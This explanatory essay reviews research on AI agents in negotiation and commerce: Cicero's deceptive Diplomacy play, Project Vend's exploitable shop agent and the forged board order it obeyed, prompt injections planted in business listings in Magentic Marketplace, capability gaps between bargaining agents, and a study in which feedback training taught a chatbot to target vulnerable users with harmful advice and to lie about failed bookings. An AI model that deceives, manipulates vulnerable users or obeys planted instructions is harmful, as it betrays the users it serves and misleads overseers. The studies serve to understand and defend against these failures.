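Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Meta said that Cicero's messages matched the moves it was planning when it wrote them, and that it broke promises only when it later found a better plan. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024). In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. A change of plan doesn't easily explain this, because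 the agreement with Germany came first. Even if every message Cicero sent was sincere, its filters also withheld warnings by design.

Diplomacy players expect to be lied to, so Cicero's deception did little harm. It may not have been why Cicero won, either. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and found that Cicero outplayed people through tactics but was still poor at persuading and deceiving them.

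### A shopkeeper that couldn't refuse

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop that made real sales in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for paying. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit.

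Claudius was good at working out what people wanted to buy. When somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It was much worse at recognizing that a customer might be trying to take advantage of it. Employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, and others used those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. The cubes had become a craze among the staff, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. It took its steepest loss when it bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

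Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item makes a profit only if its list price is more than a third above its cost. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Some of its losses had causes other than exploitation. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Its customers were also unusual in that many of them set out to make it misbehave, but ordinary customers would have had the same reason to haggle, since asking takes a few seconds, a refusal would have left them no worse off, and there was a good chance that Claudius would agree. They might not have felt guilty about it either. *The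 cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) notes that people in earlier experiments tended to treat AI counterparts less generously than humans, and that one proposed explanation is a willingness to exploit cooperative AI.

Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to give people what they asked for. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices with a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also used prompts to require it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The shop expanded to New York and London.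 Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, but it made so many changes at once that their effects are hard to separate.

Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets. Claudius needed Cash's approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On a $10 item, a 20% discount costs the shop $2 and a full refund costs it $10, so one extra refund cancels the savings from five avoided discounts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Cash was a poor check on Claudius's weaknesses because it ran on the same model and shared them.

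Customers also grew tired of asking for discounts, which must have helped, and some moved on to other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that their whole department had voted on a name for the manager. Claudius believed it, confused naming the manager with electing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. Another customer got both agents to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, but they backed out when a colleague pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures.

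Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try. They produced an official-looking, AI-generated document in which the company's board suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed it on, Cash accepted it, and everything in the machine became free. A rule to check costs can't prevent this if customers can persuade the agents that the rule no longer applies. The agents needed a way to confirm, independently of the conversation, who was giving them orders.

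### Persuading a shopping agent

Claudius dealt with people, but if customers send their own agents, a seller has to persuade a machine. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market at Microsoft in *Magentic Marketplace*. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for invented customers among 300 invented businesses, each with its own agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in some markets and building contractors in others.

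Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or parking. The assistant searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid. The customer's gain was

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price and $F$ is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. $V$ was twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $12, finding the right one for $10 is worth $14 to the customer, while a meal for $8 at a restaurant without the parking they need is worth −$8.

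When the search tool supplied the three best matches, several assistants came close to the best possible result. The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions by inventing awards, making up customer reviews, or warning of food poisoning at competing restaurants. Other businesses used prompt injection, which is text written to look like system instructions so that the assistant will obey it. A basic version contained an order to always choose this restaurant. A stronger one contained an emergency announcement and an instruction not to contact the "compromised" competitors.

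| Assistant's model | Fake awards and reviews | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Vulnerable to the strong version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often sent every payment to the cheat |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Clearly raised payments to the cheat | Often sent every payment to the cheat |

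Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* web page differs on some details. It names Sonnet 4, not Sonnet 4.5, as the model that resisted everything, and a caption describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings matter less than the kinds of weakness.

A fake award is false evidence about the restaurant, and an assistant could check it against a list of real winners. A planted instruction instead replaces the customer's goal with the seller's. Checking facts does little to prevent this, because the assistant has to recognize that it shouldn't follow instructions in a restaurant's description.

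Sellers could exploit the most common weakness without dishonesty. Every model that managed to shop properly strongly favored the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the market, 60 to 100% of assistants took the first offer, and almost none took the third. Sonnet 4.5, which the fake awards and planted instructions barely affected, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A restaurant that knew this could charge more than its competitors as long as it answered sooner, and a filter for false claims would miss it. Making the assistant wait for several offers before it pays might help, though the researchers didn't test that.

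Giving assistants a hundred search results instead of three also reduced customers' total gains, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The assistants talked to more unsuitable businesses, so a bad offer was more likely to arrive first.

### When one side has the better agent

Whether a stronger model gains at a weaker one's expense matters most to people who can't afford the stronger one. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees beforehand, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then handed over the goods.

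Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, so the real sales don't show what happens when agents differ in capability. In two of the parallel markets, which had the same people and goods, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The deals in the parallel markets were never carried out.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. An item therefore cost about $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, which is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Any money one side gained on price was lost by the other, though the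 extra deals didn't necessarily hurt anyone.

The people with Haiku agents got worse deals but didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

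Other studies find similar gaps in simulation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products with retail prices, though no money changed hands. More capable models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers, but the seller's model mattered more. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller was GPT-3.5, a weak model, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

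Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found the same asymmetry with newer models in 9,840 simulated negotiations. A buyer and a seller bargained over quantity and payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The table shows how two OpenAI models divided the profit from trading.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
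| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

Upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 helps a seller more than a buyer on average. The seller gains about 7 points against the weaker buyer and 14 against the stronger one, while the buyer gains 10 points against the weaker seller but fewer than 3 against the stronger one.

When models from different companies bargain, the more capable one doesn't reliably win. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller against the other two companies' top models. Liang and Xu conclude that which company made a model can matter more than how capable it is. But they paired only top models across companies, so they didn't test whether one company's best model would lose to another's weaker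 one.

A weak agent may cause much of its own loss. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between copies of the same model, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, even though they were instructed to refuse such contracts. The middle group did so 0.6% of the time, and the strongest never did. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers' agents spent more than their users' budgets, and agents with generous budgets gave in sooner even though they were instructed to get the lowest price. A simple program that checks the final price against the user's limit would catch the overspending but not the early concessions.

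### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling an agent what the other side wants helps it, as it should if stronger agents won because they read their opponents better. The agents negotiated simulated car sales covering ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked list of the other's priorities, and each case was run 100 times.

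The agents understood the lists, and their written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off than when neither had one. A seller who learns that a buyer badly wants fast delivery should offer it in return for a higher price, but these sellers tended to offer it and ask for too little in return. The opening price influenced the final deal far more than either side's priorities did. The final deals were no more efficient when agents had to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return.

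The researchers ran the main tests on Qwen3-235B and repeated them on DeepSeek-R1, so newer models may do better. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models against simulated opponents with preset limits and urgency. The leading models closed nearly all the deals they could, but they differed in how much they gained from those deals and how well they judged the opponent, and measuring only whether they reached a deal would miss both differences.

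In Liang and Xu's pairings, GPT-5.2's advantage as a seller came from bargaining for 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did, which requires little insight into the buyer. How patient the instructions made each side affected the split more than the model's capability did, though all the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation. A firm that needs a quick deal could therefore tell its agent that delay matters little, and so commit the agent to a harder line than the firm would take itself.

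The evidence on tone is less consistent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition between negotiating agents in which warm agents reached more deals and dominant ones claimed more of the value. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

None of this shows a strong agent finding a particular opponent's weakness and building a strategy around it, as the Go attacker did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the stronger side would be better able to do this. The shopping assistants that take the first offer show that such weaknesses exist, and an agent that bargains with the same model thousands of times would have many chances to find them.

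### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

A chatbot can learn to exploit its users without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. After each batch of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

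The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users approved of the encouragement. When a flight booking failed, it told the customer that the booking had gone through.

In these first tests, every user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then described only a minority of the users seeking therapy-style advice as vulnerable, meaning gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest preferred honest advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else.

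As a simplified example of why training produces this strategy, suppose vulnerable users approve only of harmful replies and everyone else approves only of good ones.

| Chatbot's behavior | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Harmful advice only for the vulnerable | 100% | 100% | 100% |

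Targeting vulnerable users raises overall approval by only two points, but training reinforces any improvement. The targeting is also hard to detect. When 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained on this mix scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and offensive language.

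The remedies worked poorly:

- The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn bad habits from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking task, it stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk customers out of traveling, which the filter missed.

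This case meets the four criteria for manipulation much more clearly than any of the car examples. The model's reward gives it an incentive to manipulate, it acts differently with people who respond differently, the users don't know this is happening, and the advice can ruin their lives. When the model could reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is unreliable evidence of intent.

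The users were simulated and may have been easier to tell apart than real people. But the effect persisted when the researchers removed the explicit statement that a user was gullible, and similar harmful behavior appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A chatbot that stores many details about its users can use the same details to give better advice or to identify who will approve of bad advice.
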